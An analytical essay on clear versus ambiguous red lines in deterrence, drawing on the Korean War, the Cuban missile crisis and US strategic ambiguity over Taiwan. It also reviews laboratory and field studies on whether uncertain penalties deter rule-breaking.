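People who can't tell where a line is may guess that there is no line at all. American politicians have often blamed the Korean War on this mistake. On 12 January 1950, Secretary of State Dean Acheson described a defensive perimeter that the United States would hold, running from the Aleutian Islands through Japan to the Philippines. South Korea was outside it. Acheson said countries beyond the perimeter would have to rely first on their own resistance and then on the United Nations. North Korea invaded that June, and the United States went to war to defend the South.

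Dwight Eisenhower blamed the speech during his presidential campaign in 1952. Acheson answered that the perimeter had left out Australia and New Zealand too, and nobody had attacked them. Historians don't even agree that the speech was vague. Matray (2002), in *Dean Acheson's Press Club Speech Reexamined*, cites one who found it too explicit and another who thought it was deliberately ambiguous, to restrain both Koreas. (Writers often attribute a similar aim to American policy on Taiwan.)

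Matray concludes from Soviet documents that Acheson's speech had little if any effect on the decision to invade. North Korea needed the approval of the Soviet leader, Joseph Stalin, who worried about American intervention until the war began. The historian Kathryn Weathersby argued in an American RadioWorks interview that Stalin had changed his mind at the start of January, before Acheson spoke, probably because he had learned of a secret American policy paper. Other historians, relying on an interview with a former Soviet official, believe that the speech did influence him.

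Stalin had other evidence to weigh. The United States had withdrawn its troops from South Korea in 1949, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Did Dean Acheson Unintentionally Encourage the Start of the Korean War?* (2026) reports that the House of Representatives rejected an aid bill for the country nine days after Acheson's speech. But by the spring, Weathersby told American RadioWorks, there were signs of growing American determination in Asia. A clearer statement might not have prevented the war, because in January 1950 the American government wanted to limit its commitments in Asia. An honest red line would probably have left South Korea out, and the government would then have changed its mind after the invasion.

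Critics make a similar argument about Kuwait. On 25 July 1990, as Iraqi troops gathered near the border, the American ambassador, April Glaspie, told Saddam Hussein that the United States took no position on Iraq's border dispute with Kuwait. Iraq invaded eight days later. But Glaspie had also said that the dispute should be settled peacefully, and Tariq Aziz, then Iraq's foreign minister, later denied that she had given Iraq a green light. As with Korea, showing that the warning was weak is easier than showing that a stronger one would have prevented the invasion.

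### Having to act when tested

A target may also understand a vague warning and cross the line anyway. The enforcer then has to decide what the warning meant, often in a hurry. In September 1962, President John F. Kennedy warned that "the gravest issues would arise" if the Soviet Union put offensive missiles in Cuba, and said that the United States would act if Cuba became able to attack it, but not how. When American officials discovered Soviet missiles there in October, Kennedy told his advisers, "Last month I should have said that we don't care." But since he had warned against the missiles, he thought doing nothing would now increase the danger.

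Sagan treats this as the strongest example of the commitment trap. Kennedy felt he had to respond, but his vagueness had left him free to choose between a naval blockade and an air strike, for which his staff had already drafted a speech. He chose the blockade. When he announced it, he made a new and much more specific threat. If anyone launched a nuclear missile from Cuba at any country in the Western Hemisphere, the United States would retaliate in full against the Soviet Union.

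## Taiwan: one unclear commitment that restrains two governments

Enforcers usually aim a vague warning at one opponent, but the United States uses its silence about whether it would defend Taiwan to restrain two governments. It wants China to fear that an attack on the island would mean war with America, and it wants Taiwan not to count on American help.

### What the United States has promised

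Taiwan has had its own government since 1949, when the Nationalists lost the Chinese civil war and retreated there. China's Communist government claims the island and has never ruled out taking it by force. The United States signed a treaty to defend Taiwan in 1954, but gave up the treaty as part of recognising the government in Beijing in 1979.

Congress then passed the Taiwan Relations Act, which declared that any attempt to settle Taiwan's future by other than peaceful means, including boycotts and embargoes, would be "of grave concern to the United States". The Act also committed the United States to selling Taiwan defensive weapons and to keeping its own capacity to resist the use of force, but it did not promise to use that capacity. It leaves the president and Congress to decide what to do if Taiwan is in danger. According to The Foreign Service Journal (2021), Richard Haass and David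 Sacks of the Council on Foreign Relations read the Act this way and conclude that successive US governments have avoided saying whether they would defend the island.

In 1982, President Ronald Reagan gave Taiwan the Six Assurances, which included assurances that the United States had not agreed to set a date for ending arms sales to Taiwan or to consult Beijing about them. Under its "One China" policy, the United States recognises the Beijing government as China's only legal government and "acknowledges" the Chinese claim to Taiwan without endorsing it. Matt Turpin explains in Brookings' *The case for greater clarity and less ambiguity in the Taiwan Strait* that the policy opposes unilateral changes by either side and requires any settlement to be peaceful and have the consent of Taiwan's people.

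China knows that the United States objects to an invasion of Taiwan, but not whether it would fight to stop one. China also can't be sure which acts short of invasion, such as a blockade, a cyber attack or the seizure of a small outlying island, would bring a military response. The demand on Taiwan is unclear too, because the United States has never listed the steps towards independence that would make it withdraw its support.

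The United States is also vague about whether Taiwan is a sovereign state. Brookings' *American ambiguity on Taiwan's sovereignty increases the island's safety* defends this vagueness but finds more need for clarity about defence. A government could therefore clarify its position on one and not the other.

### Deterring both sides at once

Dual deterrence means restraining two opposed parties with one uncertain commitment. In *The Ambiguity of Strategic Clarity*, Johnston, Tsai and colleagues (2021) explain how the effects on China and Taiwan support each other. China may assume the worst about American resolve and hold back. Taiwan, unsure of American help, avoids moving towards independence, which gives China less reason to attack. They argue that fear of Taiwanese independence helped cause China's military exercises in 1996 and a near-crisis in 2007 over a Taiwanese referendum on joining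 the United Nations.

Suppose, using invented numbers, that China would gain 30 by taking Taiwan, but that American intervention would subtract 100 from that, leaving a net loss of 70. China then holds back if it thinks the chance of intervention is above 30 percent. Suppose also that Taiwan would gain 20 by declaring independence if the United States intervened to protect it, but lose 30 otherwise. Taiwan then holds back if it thinks the chance of intervention is below 60 percent. Any chance between 30 and 60 percent restrains both governments. The United States would stop restraining Taiwan if it firmly promised to intervene, and would stop restraining China if it firmly refused.

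| China's loss if America intervenes | China holds back if the chance is | Taiwan holds back if the chance is | Chances that restrain both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | above 30% | below 60% | 30% to 60% |
| 45 | above 67% | below 60% | none |
| 25 | China attacks anyway | below 60% | none |

As China grows stronger and would lose less in a war with America, the range of chances of intervention that restrain both governments shrinks and then disappears. If China's loss would be 45, no single chance of intervention can restrain both governments if they both believe it. If the loss would be 25, even certain intervention wouldn't deter China.

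### Moral hazard in alliances

People often take more risks when somebody else will bear part of any loss. Economists call this moral hazard, and Benson makes it the main explanation for ambiguous alliances. A country with a guaranteed protector may resist its enemy more firmly, which the protector wants, but it may also provoke the enemy, hoping to gain something.

The 1954 treaty shows how a protector can be firm about one place and vague about another. Chiang Kai-shek's Nationalists held Taiwan, the nearby Pescadores and several small islands near the Chinese mainland, including Quemoy, which Communist forces were shelling. The United States promised to defend Taiwan and the Pescadores, but the treaty would cover the other islands only if they became "such other territories as may be determined by mutual agreement". Both sides launched skirmishes around these islands, so American officials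 would have struggled to tell who had started a fight there. A firm promise to defend them might have let Chiang draw the United States into a war on the mainland.

Most protectors first try a simpler promise, to help only if the other side attacks. In Benson's count of alliances, conditional promises outnumber ambiguous ones by three to one. In the example above, a promise to defend Taiwan only if it hadn't declared independence would make intervention certain after an unprovoked attack and rule it out after a declaration. Both governments would hold back even with China's loss at 45. But the protector must be able to tell an unprovoked attack from a provoked one, and it couldn't reliably do that at Quemoy.

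Schelling saw the treatment of Quemoy as a mistake, since an enemy that notices a loophole will doubt the whole threat. Benson replies that Schelling left out the ally. If protectors hedged only when they were unwilling to fight, an enemy could safely read any hedge as weakness. But a protector that is willing to fight would also hedge if it worried that its ally was reckless, so the enemy can't tell which kind of protector it faces. This argument holds only while the ally might plausibly be reckless. If Taiwan is plainly cautious, China has more reason to think that the United States is vague because it has doubts about fighting.

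### When each side plans for the worst

In Benson's model, an ambiguous commitment gives a known probability of intervention. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* models a commitment whose odds neither China nor Taiwan knows. A great power chooses whether to protect a smaller actor from another great power. Neutrality invites aggression, and a promise of protection leads the smaller actor to spend less on its own defence. Leaving the odds unknown deters most, because China then behaves as if the United States would defend Taiwan, while Taiwan behaves as if the United States would not.

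An unknown chance of American intervention can restrain both governments even when no known chance would, as in the earlier example with China's loss at 45. Suppose the chance could be anything from 20 to 80 percent. A cautious Chinese government fears that intervention is likely, so it plans on 80 percent, expects to lose 36 for a gain of 30, and holds back. A cautious Taiwanese government fears that intervention is unlikely, so it plans on 20 percent and also holds back.

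Ambiguity restrains both governments only if both are pessimists. If they were optimists, China would plan on a 20 percent chance of American intervention and attack, while Taiwan would plan on an 80 percent chance and declare independence. The policy would then restrain neither government, whereas a clear promise to defend Taiwan would still deter China, and a clear refusal would still restrain Taiwan.

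In the model, only a great power sufficiently stronger than its rival can use the strategy, a limit that matters more each year. Once China is about as powerful as the United States, it can offer its own security guarantees, and a Taiwan that doubts American protection might change sides. The United States then does better to promise protection outright, accepting somewhat weaker deterrence to keep Taiwan on its side. The paper uses this to explain why great powers extend more guarantees when they are evenly matched, as with NATO and the Warsaw Pact, and why the United States seemed about to abandon ambiguity over Taiwan.

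The military balance has shifted. In *A strategy for staying out*, Kavanagh (2026) points out that the commitment demanded little of the United States in 1979 because it dominated the Taiwan Strait. The Brookings paper also cites the 2025 US National Security Strategy, which accepts that China could in some scenarios gain enough of a military advantage to make defending Taiwan impossible. But Kavanagh concludes the opposite of what the model implies. She wants the United States to rule out fighting for Taiwan, help it to arm, and hand it responsibility for its own defence by 2030. The Quincy Institute's *Beyond Strategic Ambiguity* also recommends this kind of clarity. A weaker protector has a reason to stop being vague, but whether it should promise more or less depends on how much it values what it is protecting.

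### The argument for a clear promise

In *Foreign Affairs* in 2020, Haass and Sacks made the best-known case for a promise. They called for a policy making explicit that America "would respond to any Chinese use of force against Taiwan". The American Conservative's *'Strategic Clarity' on Taiwan Is Clearly Mad* quotes this passage in order to attack it.

Sacks restated the argument in the University of Washington's *David Sacks Interview* (2026). For decades China couldn't have conquered Taiwan, and its leaders cared more about trade with America. Now it is building the forces to do so, and Sacks considers President Xi Jinping much more willing to take risks. He fears that Xi, once he has a credible military option, will convince himself that the United States won't intervene. A promise to defend Taiwan is supposed to prevent Xi from interpreting the uncertainty so optimistically.

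Sacks distinguishes a war of choice, which China starts because it expects to win easily, from a war of necessity, which it starts because it believes it is about to lose Taiwan for good. He thinks a declaration of independence would bring a war of necessity whatever the United States had promised. Taiwanese voters know this, and few support immediate independence. If this is right, Chinese threats already restrain Taiwan, and American vagueness adds little restraint.

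Sacks also says the promise would not be a "blank check" and that Taiwan would have to maintain the status quo, but this condition needs more detail than he gives it. If the United States would fight even after Taiwan declared independence, the promise does nothing to restrain Taiwan. If the United States wouldn't fight in that case, it has to decide in advance what counts as a declaration and whether smaller steps toward independence would also cancel the promise.

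Turpin argues in a Brookings paper that a government that won't say whether it would fight can't easily prepare its public for war, organise allies, or plan with Taiwan's armed forces how their units would fight together. Vagueness can therefore make intervention less likely, as well as harder to predict. Chinese leaders may also notice the lack of preparation and see an opportunity.

### The argument for staying vague

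Opponents of a US promise to respond to an invasion of Taiwan worry that China might then test everything short of one. The Belfer Center's *Debating U.S. Commitments to Taiwan* summarises a February 2026 debate on the question between two teams of Harvard students. A long blockade or a series of cyber attacks could kill many people without counting as an invasion. China could also plan around a predictable response. The summary suggests a compromise, with a firm line against invasion and continued vagueness about blockades and lesser pressure.

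ChinaTalk's *Strategic Ambiguity vs Clarity* partly credits ambiguity with keeping China's military actions below the level of open war. It also warns that a firm commitment could let China and Taiwan dictate American military decisions. But Modern War Institute's *The Corcyra Dilemma* argues that an attack can change the value of the commitment it tests, so a government that carefully avoided promising to fight may find that it can no longer stay out.

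Another argument for ambiguity is that doubt about American help lets Chinese leaders hope that Taiwan will eventually give in without a war. A guarantee to defend Taiwan might end that hope and leave force as the only route to unification. Mazza (2021), in *Shoot It Straight on Taiwan*, calls this argument compelling but questions its assumption that Xi still expects peaceful unification. Polls available to Xi show that the share of people in Taiwan who identify as solely Taiwanese rose from 17.6 percent in 1992 to 64.3 percent.

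*Adapting US Taiwan policy for a new strategic reality* (Hass and Blanchette, 2026) reports on a series of expert workshops in which no participant wanted to leave American policy exactly as it was. Hass and Blanchette conclude that mainstream supporters of clarity and ambiguity disagree mainly about how Beijing interprets American signals. Without better evidence on this question, neither side has much reason to change its mind.

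### Whether ambiguity is a choice

Rovner argues in *Ambiguity Is a Fact, Not a Policy* (2021) that much of this debate is irrelevant, because no promise could make American intervention certain. Nobody knows whether a president would risk war with a nuclear power until the moment comes, and the next president may decide differently. Even a sincere promise to resist "unprovoked aggression" leaves both words open to interpretation. China might attack unpopulated areas, or disable Taiwan's military networks without killing anyone. Rovner would rather make Chinese leaders doubt that they could control a war, for example by quietly revealing that American intelligence would detect their preparations.

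Mazza replies that every alliance has this problem. During the Cold War, American leaders managed to persuade the Soviet Union that they might fight a nuclear war over half of Berlin.

Rovner is right that some doubt would remain, but a promise could still reduce it. If China came to see the chance of American intervention as 80 percent rather than 50, that could decide whether it attacks. Rovner also cites survey evidence that a clear American commitment would make Taiwanese people more willing to fight and more supportive of independence. If that evidence is right, people respond to what the United States says even when its promises are uncertain.

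### What Taiwanese people say they would do

That evidence comes from Johnston and colleagues, who ran two survey experiments on random samples of Taiwan's population. They don't say in their article how many people took part.

In a November 2019 study, participants read one of six versions of a story in which China attacked Taiwan. The United States stayed neutral, hesitated or came to Taiwan's defence, and Taiwan had or had not declared independence beforehand. Participants then rated their willingness to fight on a ten-point scale. Willingness rose as American support became firmer. It was lower if Taiwan had declared independence, even when the United States intervened.

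In November 2020, the researchers used similar scenarios but asked about support for independence. When American help was uncertain, 39 percent of respondents were likely to support it (15 percent very likely and 24 percent somewhat likely). When help was certain, 47 percent were (20 and 27 percent). Johnston and colleagues conclude that a clear commitment could strengthen deterrence by making Taiwan harder to conquer, but could also weaken it by making independence more attractive. They suggest that the United States would deter China best by credibly committing both to defend Taiwan and to prevent its formal independence.

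Mazza objects that the independence question came after China had already used force in the story, so the answers can't show whether an American promise would lead Taiwan to provoke an attack. He argues that the answers may even support the case for clarity. If an attack would increase support for independence, and American help would increase it further, China has more to lose by attacking.

The objection is a good one because people who would demand independence after an invasion might still vote for caution in peacetime, and dual deterrence is meant to restrain peacetime behaviour. To test for moral hazard, researchers would have to tell people about the American commitment before any attack and then ask what they wanted their government to do. Even then, a change in opinion would matter only if Taiwan's leaders acted on it.

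The results on willingness to fight also cast doubt on the assumption in *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* that a promise of protection makes Taiwan do less for its own defence. Hass and Blanchette report that Taiwanese support for higher defence spending, longer conscription and armed resistance depends on believing that the United States would intervene. People may see little point in paying for a defence they expect to fail. Hass and Blanchette warn of a spiral in which doubts about American help lead Taiwan to prepare less, which makes Americans less inclined to help.

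Taiwan's defence spending gives the model some support, however. It fell below 2 percent of GDP under an earlier president, Ma Ying-jeou. The current president, Lai Ching-te, has pledged to raise it to 5 percent, at a time when the American government openly expects its partners to do more. But in his University of Washington interview, Sacks also attributes the change to China's crackdown in Hong Kong and Russia's invasion of Ukraine, so American pressure can't be the only cause.

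Wang (2025), in *Strategic Ambiguity or Strategic Clarity*, examines two decades of Taiwanese survey data and finds that ambiguity remains crucial to peace. Wang adds that American policy needs adjusting as China becomes more assertive, and that the United States needn't choose between complete ambiguity and complete clarity.

### From Biden's pledges to Trump's silence

President Joe Biden said more than once that the United States would defend Taiwan. Each time, according to Econlib's *Pointless wars*, other officials walked the statement back. China could have believed the president, who would make the decision, or the officials, who said that nothing had changed. The policy remained ambiguous, but Biden's pledges probably made intervention seem more likely.

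President Donald Trump has moved the other way. After meeting Xi in Beijing in May 2026, he told reporters that Xi had asked whether he would defend Taiwan. He said he had replied, "I don't talk about that," and added that only he knew the answer. According to the Foreign Policy Research Institute's *Losing the Ambiguity, Missing the Strategy*, he also called a $14 billion arms package for Taiwan a "good negotiating chip" with China. He had discussed arms sales with Xi, and he dismissed the Reagan-era assurances as a long way in the past. He accused Taiwan's leaders of seeking independence "because they want to get into a war", and said he didn't want to travel 9,500 miles to fight one.

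Official policy changed much less. Trump said that nothing had changed, and Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, warned that taking Taiwan by force would be a "terrible mistake". Xi wanted the United States to say that it "opposes" Taiwanese independence, rather than that it "does not support" it, the usual wording. He asked again when he visited the White House in September. Trump said afterwards that they hadn't talked about Taiwan much and that Xi "understands very much how I feel". Chew (2026) notes in *Trump and Xi didn't 'talk much' about Taiwan* that such vagueness does not contradict the One China policy.

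The two leaders met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Xinhua's *Xi says China-U.S. relations generally stable, positive* (2026) reported Trump as saying that the United States does not support Taiwanese independence. Xinhua, China's state news agency, would have had good reason to report a stronger statement, so Trump probably kept to the usual wording. He had not yet approved the arms package, according to ABC News' *Xi tells Trump US must do 'the right thing' over Taiwan* (2026).

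Trump's refusal to answer Xi is in one sense closer to traditional strategic ambiguity than Biden's pledges were. But the Foreign Policy Research Institute calls the overall result "unstrategic ambiguity". Under the traditional policy, people generally understood that the United States was more likely to intervene if China was to blame for a crisis than if Taiwan was. Trump's remarks suggested that he might blame Taiwan regardless of which side was at fault, and that its security might depend on a trade deal.

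This difference affects deterrence even if the average chance of intervention stays the same. Suppose China expects a 70 percent chance of intervention after an unprovoked attack, and Taiwan expects a 20 percent chance of help after declaring independence. With China's loss at 45, as in the second row of the table, both hold back. Now suppose the president's decision depends on his mood or on trade talks, so the chance is 45 percent whoever is to blame. China then expects to lose about 20 by attacking, for a gain of 30, so it attacks. Taiwan still holds back, but it has lost part of its reward for being cautious. Strategic ambiguity leaves both governments unsure what the United States will do, but they still need to believe that their own behaviour affects the US decision.

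The Foreign Policy Research Institute advises against reading too much into Trump's words, since he often doesn't act on them, and Congress and many officials still support Taiwan. But Cheng Li-wun, who chairs Taiwan's main opposition party, has already welcomed his comments, which she treated as opposition to independence. During a visit to the United States in June, she seemed to favour keeping Taiwan equally distant from the United States and China. *Strategic Ambiguity or Commitment* predicts that a protector facing a rival of similar strength will have to worry about this kind of drift, although one politician's remarks are slim evidence for it.

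### Why decades of peace don't settle the question

China has not invaded Taiwan since the United States adopted its present policy in 1979, and Taiwan has not declared independence. Supporters of ambiguity can cite both facts, but Sacks attributes the peace mainly to China's military weakness, and the Hudson Institute credits American clarity and denies that ambiguity was ever official policy. Benson, who defends ambiguous commitments, accepts that the American commitment might have had nothing to do with the peace. Records of private discussions in Beijing and Taipei could help decide between these explanations, but outsiders can't see them.

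A long peace is also weaker evidence than it seems, because wars of this kind are rare under almost any policy. Suppose one policy carries a 1 percent risk of war each year and another carries 2 percent. Over the 47 years from 1979 to 2026, the safer policy would have about a 62 percent chance of keeping the peace throughout, and the more dangerous one about a 39 percent chance. Someone who thought in 1979 that the actual policy was equally likely to carry either risk should now be only about 62 percent confident that it carried the lower one.

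Even if ambiguity reduced the risk, a clear promise might have reduced it more. The United States hasn't tried that policy since 1979, so there is no record to compare. And if ambiguity worked because China was weak and cautious, its success would be little evidence of how well it will work against a stronger China.

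## Evidence on whether unclear threats deter more than clear ones

Researchers can't test how a clearer American promise would have changed the past half-century in the Taiwan Strait, but they can run experiments that offer people the same temptation under a clear threat and an unclear one. In most of these experiments, people don't know how likely or severe punishment will be. Few experiments leave people unsure which acts break the rule, although this is the kind of vagueness that can deter permitted acts.

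### Unclear odds and unclear fines

In *The Virtues of Uncertainty in Law*, Baker, Harel and Kugler (2004) gave 44 students at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem 27 choices. In each, a student could keep 40 shekels (about $8 at the time) or take another 30 and risk a fine. Taking the extra 30 was always profitable on average.

Sometimes the students knew the exact risk, such as a 30 percent chance of a 50-shekel fine. Sometimes they knew that a coin toss would decide between two chances of getting caught, such as 20 and 40 percent, or between two fines, such as 40 and 60 shekels. Sometimes they knew the two possibilities but not how likely each was. The average chance of getting caught and the average fine were the same in all three cases. The table gives the share of choices in which students took the money.

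| | Exact fine known | Coin toss between two fines | Two fines, odds unknown |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exact chance of getting caught known | 57% | 40% | 37% |
| Coin toss between two chances | 45% | 33% | 29% |
| Two chances, odds unknown | 39% | 33% | 23% |

Students took the money in 57 percent of choices when they knew everything and in 23 percent when they knew least. Coin tosses with known odds accounted for most of this drop, lowering the figure to 33 percent. Hiding the odds lowered it by another ten points, but that may have been luck. If hiding the odds had no real effect, a gap this large would still appear about 7 percent of the time when the hidden odds concerned the chance of getting caught, and 10 percent of the time when they concerned the fine.

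So the students mainly disliked gambling, and an enforcer could use this without hiding anything, for example by announcing that a coin toss will decide each offender's fine. A 2012 experiment by DeAngelo and Charness supports this. People broke a rule less often when they didn't know which of two enforcement regimes they would face, even though they knew the odds of each.

Salmon and Shniderman (2019), in *Ambiguity in criminal punishment*, looked for ambiguity aversion in an experiment about paying taxes. They found weak evidence of it at best, and concluded that enforcers could gain little by exploiting it. They also found that people responded much as standard theory predicts when known odds of punishment changed, but hardly responded when unknown odds changed. An enforcer that hides its odds may therefore get little extra deterrence from catching more people. If the same holds when the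 odds fall, the enforcer could cut back its efforts without many people noticing.

The strongest laboratory evidence for vagueness comes from *The Framing of Information and Effective Enforcement Mechanisms* (2020), an experiment with 424 students at the University of California, San Diego. Each student received a card numbered from 1 to 5 and earned $2 for each point they reported, so a student with a 1 could earn $10 instead of $2 by claiming a 5. Students said in advance what they would report for each possible card, which let the researchers see every lie.

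One group faced no checks. The others faced a 20 percent chance of a check and a fine for lying, which the researchers described in four ways:

- The fine is $5.
- The fine is $3 or $7, with equal chance.
- The fine is at least $3.
- The fine is at most $7.

The actual fines behind the last two descriptions were also $3 or $7, each equally likely. Claiming a 5 earned $9 on average under every description, while an honest student with a lower card could earn at most $8.

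The description "at least $3" deterred lying the most. Students with a 3 lied about 31 percentage points less often under it than when they knew the fine was $5, and about 19 points less often than when they knew it was $3 or $7. "At most $7" deterred lying somewhat more than the fixed $5 fine but no more than the known gamble between $3 and $7. The shares of students who always told the truth and who always claimed a 5 were similar under most descriptions, so vagueness mainly affected those who lied about some cards and not others.

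This suggests that vagueness works best when people can imagine something worse than the actual penalty. In a follow-up with 190 other students, those who heard "at least $3" expected to pay about $5.30 if caught, compared with about $4.60 for those who heard "at most $7". About half expected a larger fine than the average offender would pay. Across both groups, students expected to pay about $5 on average, which was correct, so the researchers concluded that overestimating the fines didn't explain why vagueness had worked. But they had first excluded the people whom an open-ended threat would frighten most, seven students in the "at least $3" group who guessed that the average fine was more than $10, the most anyone could earn.

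Stating the exact fine may also have discouraged complete honesty. With no checks, 23 percent of students told the truth about every card, compared with 3 percent when they knew the fine was $5 and about 10 percent under the other descriptions. Some students may have treated a fixed fine as the price of lying. However, everybody in the experiment knew that lying was against the rules, so the results show only the effect of unclear consequences when the demand is clear.

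### When punishment is likely

Vagueness about the odds of detection can backfire if people already expect to get caught. *The Impact of Ambiguity-induced Error in Offender Decision-making* (Midgette, Loughran and Tahamont, 2021) describes experiments from 1991 in which students imagined deciding whether to cheat on their taxes. Vague odds made them more honest when the chance of detection was close to zero, and less honest when detection was almost certain. Researchers later found some evidence of the same reversal in a survey of college students and in data from Pathways to Desistance, a long-term study of serious young offenders. But the paper also cites experiments from 2020 in which vagueness about the risk of arrest didn't change how attractive a crime seemed.

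A simple explanation is that vague odds leave room for error mostly in one direction. If someone thinks the chance of getting caught is about 5 percent, the true chance could be much higher but not much lower. If they think it is about 95 percent, any large error would be in the offender's favor.

Students at Purdue University played a game as either a police officer or a driver, though the instructions described these roles in neutral words. The officer decided how heavily to patrol two roads, and could show the driver the level of patrols on each road or only the total. The driver chose whether to speed on one of the roads. Hiding the split made drivers more cautious when patrols were light. When patrols were heavy, it made them more likely to speed, presumably because they hoped to pick the less heavily patrolled road.

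In some rounds, officers earned more if the driver didn't speed, so they had to patrol heavily enough to make speeding not worth the risk. At that level, hiding the split encouraged drivers to speed. Officers did better by revealing it, and did so 74 percent of the time when they had the choice. In other rounds, the same officers earned money from fines, so they wanted drivers to speed. Patrols were lighter, and at those levels hiding the split deterred speeding. Officers again did better by revealing it, and did so in about two-thirds of these rounds.

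This is some evidence that an enforcer that cares only about prevention won't always prefer secrecy. An enforcer that catches few offenders may gain from hiding the odds of being caught, while one that catches nearly everyone has little to gain and may lose some deterrence. But the officers in the game hid their patrols, not the speed limit, so the game doesn't show whether they would have hidden the rule itself.

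### Unclear rules

In the earlier model, doubt about whether an act is forbidden has the same effect as doubt about whether the enforcer will punish it. Suppose a factory wants to release some waste. If it knows the release is illegal but inspectors catch only half of all offenders, it expects to pay half the fine on average. It expects to pay the same if inspectors catch everyone but there is only an even chance that the law forbids the release. Someone who decides by the average fine should treat the two cases alike.

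Feldman and Teichman (2009), in *Are All Legal Probabilities Created Equal?*, gave several hundred students in Israel and the United States different versions of a hypothetical scenario. The expected punishment was the same in every version, but the source of the uncertainty varied. Participants were less likely to comply when the content of the law was unclear than when the law was clear but imperfectly enforced.

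A plausible reason is that people don't obey the law only to avoid punishment. Someone who breaks a clear law knows they are doing wrong, even if nobody catches them. If the law is unclear, people can tell themselves that the act is probably allowed, and they may also expect a court to be lenient or their neighbours to be understanding.

When a rule is unclear, complying means avoiding an act that may be legal. Feldman and Teichman's participants were less willing to do this than the expected punishment alone would suggest. An unclear red line may therefore deter fewer permitted acts than the model predicts, and an enforcer may need a penalty of more than twice the gain before vagueness deters any. But the study compared two kinds of doubt, so it doesn't show how many permitted acts people give up under an unclear rule compared with a clear, reliably enforced one. Participants also described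 what they would do in a hypothetical situation, with nothing at stake.

Midgette and colleagues studied 24/7 Sobriety, a programme that South Dakota and Montana both run for people with drink-driving convictions. Participants take a breath test every morning and evening, and anyone who fails goes to jail almost at once, usually for 12 to 48 hours. In South Dakota, any alcohol counts as a violation. Montana allows a very low blood alcohol level, up to 0.02. Participants in both states know the limit, but those in Montana can't easily tell whether a drink will have worn off enough for them to pass the next test.

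The researchers compared 3,814 people who joined the programme after a second drink-driving offence. In the first 30 days, 59 percent of participants in Montana failed a test, compared with 30 percent in South Dakota. The gap was still 27 to 28 percentage points after the researchers matched people with similar backgrounds. It shrank to about 20 points after 180 days, perhaps because participants had learned from experience.

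A difference between the two states' populations probably doesn't explain the gap. Some participants wore ankle monitors instead of taking breath tests, and both states had the same rule for these monitors. Those participants' violation rates over the first 30 days did not differ significantly between the states.

Midgette and colleagues conclude that people who face almost certain punishment seek out ambiguity. A difference in expected punishment would also explain much of the result. A drink shortly before a test is certain to bring a night in jail in South Dakota but might not in Montana, so the average punishment for drinking is lower in Montana. Montana's lenient limit may also have led people to have one drink, and then another. To separate these explanations, researchers would need a group that faced the same limit but could easily check their own alcohol level, for example with a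 personal breathalyser.

Whatever the explanation, Montana's limit was harder to judge and people crossed it more often, even though it was more generous. This fits the earlier model, in which people commit more forbidden acts when the line is vague if the penalty isn't large compared with the gain. The penalty here was a day or two in jail, and many of these people evidently thought a drink was worth the risk. The study counts violations, so it doesn't measure the effect on permitted acts. Some of the 41 percent who passed every test in the first month may have avoided alcohol completely for fear of misjudging the limit, giving up a drink that Montana allowed.

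South Dakota openly forbade more than Montana did, and its participants had fewer violations. This suggests that an enforcer that wants to prevent harm would do better to make its rules stricter than to make them vague.

### Threats between states

Researchers can't randomly assign whether a government's threat is clear or unclear, so they have to rely on historical cases, in which the enforcer chose its wording for its own reasons.

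The many documents now public from the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962 show that the United States and the Soviet Union drew a total of eleven red lines, and that leaders often combined a clear demand with an unclear consequence. In his September warning, for example, President Kennedy named things that the Soviet Union must not put in Cuba, including offensive missiles and organised combat troops, but did not say how the United States would respond.

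A clear demand leaves no grey area where the opponent can advance and then claim to have done nothing wrong, while an unclear consequence lets the enforcer choose how to respond. Clear wording matters less if everybody already recognises the line, such as a border or the first use of a nuclear weapon.

But the crisis is better evidence of how leaders word their threats than of which wording works. The Soviet Union crossed Kennedy's line even though his demand was clear, but Moscow had decided to send the missiles months before his September warning, so he may have spoken too late. The Soviet Union also had about 41,000 troops in Cuba. It later withdrew most of them, mainly because its relations with Fidel Castro had soured, not because of American threats.

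The Cuban missile crisis also suggests that an enforcer can still use a red line after someone has crossed it. For a short time, the violator doesn't know whether a response is coming and may make concessions to avoid one. Kennedy held off bombing the missile sites, and the Soviet Union removed the missiles in return for an American promise not to invade Cuba and a secret agreement to remove American missiles from Turkey. An enforcer that has promised one particular response has less room to bargain this way, because accepting a deal would break that promise.

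The Soviet blockade of West Berlin in 1948 is weak evidence that clear lines deter more than unclear ones. The Western powers had a written agreement with the Soviet Union on air routes to the city, but none on road and rail access. The Soviet Union closed the roads and railways and left the air routes open, and the West supplied the city by plane for almost a year. The missing agreement probably made the blockade easier to justify. However, the Soviet Union could close a road without firing a shot, while stopping the planes would have meant shooting them down, so it might have made the same choice even if the agreement had covered every route.

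Of the economic sanctions threats that governments made between 1971 and 2000, 74 percent specified what the target had to do, but only 47 percent specified what would happen if it refused. Threats with specific demands also succeeded more often. This matches the pattern in the missile crisis and suggests that governments value clear demands more than clear consequences.

The success of specific demands in these sanctions figures doesn't show that a vague red line would deter less, for two reasons. First, governments may be more specific when they want something small that the target was likely to give them anyway. Second, many sanctions threats are meant to make the target do something, such as release a prisoner or change a trade law, and the target can't comply without knowing what the enforcer wants. When a threat is meant to stop the target from acting, the target can obey a vague demand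 by refraining from more than the enforcer asked.

Russia's nuclear threats during the war in Ukraine are the main recent case. Sinovets (2023), in *Fifty shades of red*, argues that Russia's ambiguous red lines spread fear of nuclear war and have reduced escalation by deterring its opponents. Western governments were cautious about what they sent to Ukraine, especially at first, but Russia's nuclear arsenal would have made them cautious however its leaders had worded their threats. There is also no clear Russian red line to compare with the vague ones, many of which the West eventually crossed without a nuclear response.

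Surveys do not show how a vague threat affects the government it is meant to deter. The experiment with the fictional President Smith tested how Americans judge a leader who makes a threat, and the Taiwan surveys polled the people being protected.

### From students to companies and governments

Most of these experiments use small penalties. The largest fine in the Jerusalem experiment was about 2.3 times what a student could gain, and students in the card game who claimed a 5 kept at least $3 even if caught. In the model, vagueness deters the most permitted acts when the penalty is at least ten times the gain. A company that could lose its largest market, or a government that could start a nuclear war, faces a penalty of that size. Universities don't let researchers impose such losses on students, so the experiments provide the weakest evidence for cases where the model predicts that vagueness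 will deter the most permitted acts.

Uncertainty in the laboratory is also more clearly defined. Baker and colleagues told students that the chance of getting caught was, for example, either 20 or 40 percent, but a government facing a vague threat has no such list of possibilities. The results for "at least $3" suggest that open-ended uncertainty deters more than uncertainty within known limits. If so, vague red lines would deter more than the vague threats in most experiments.

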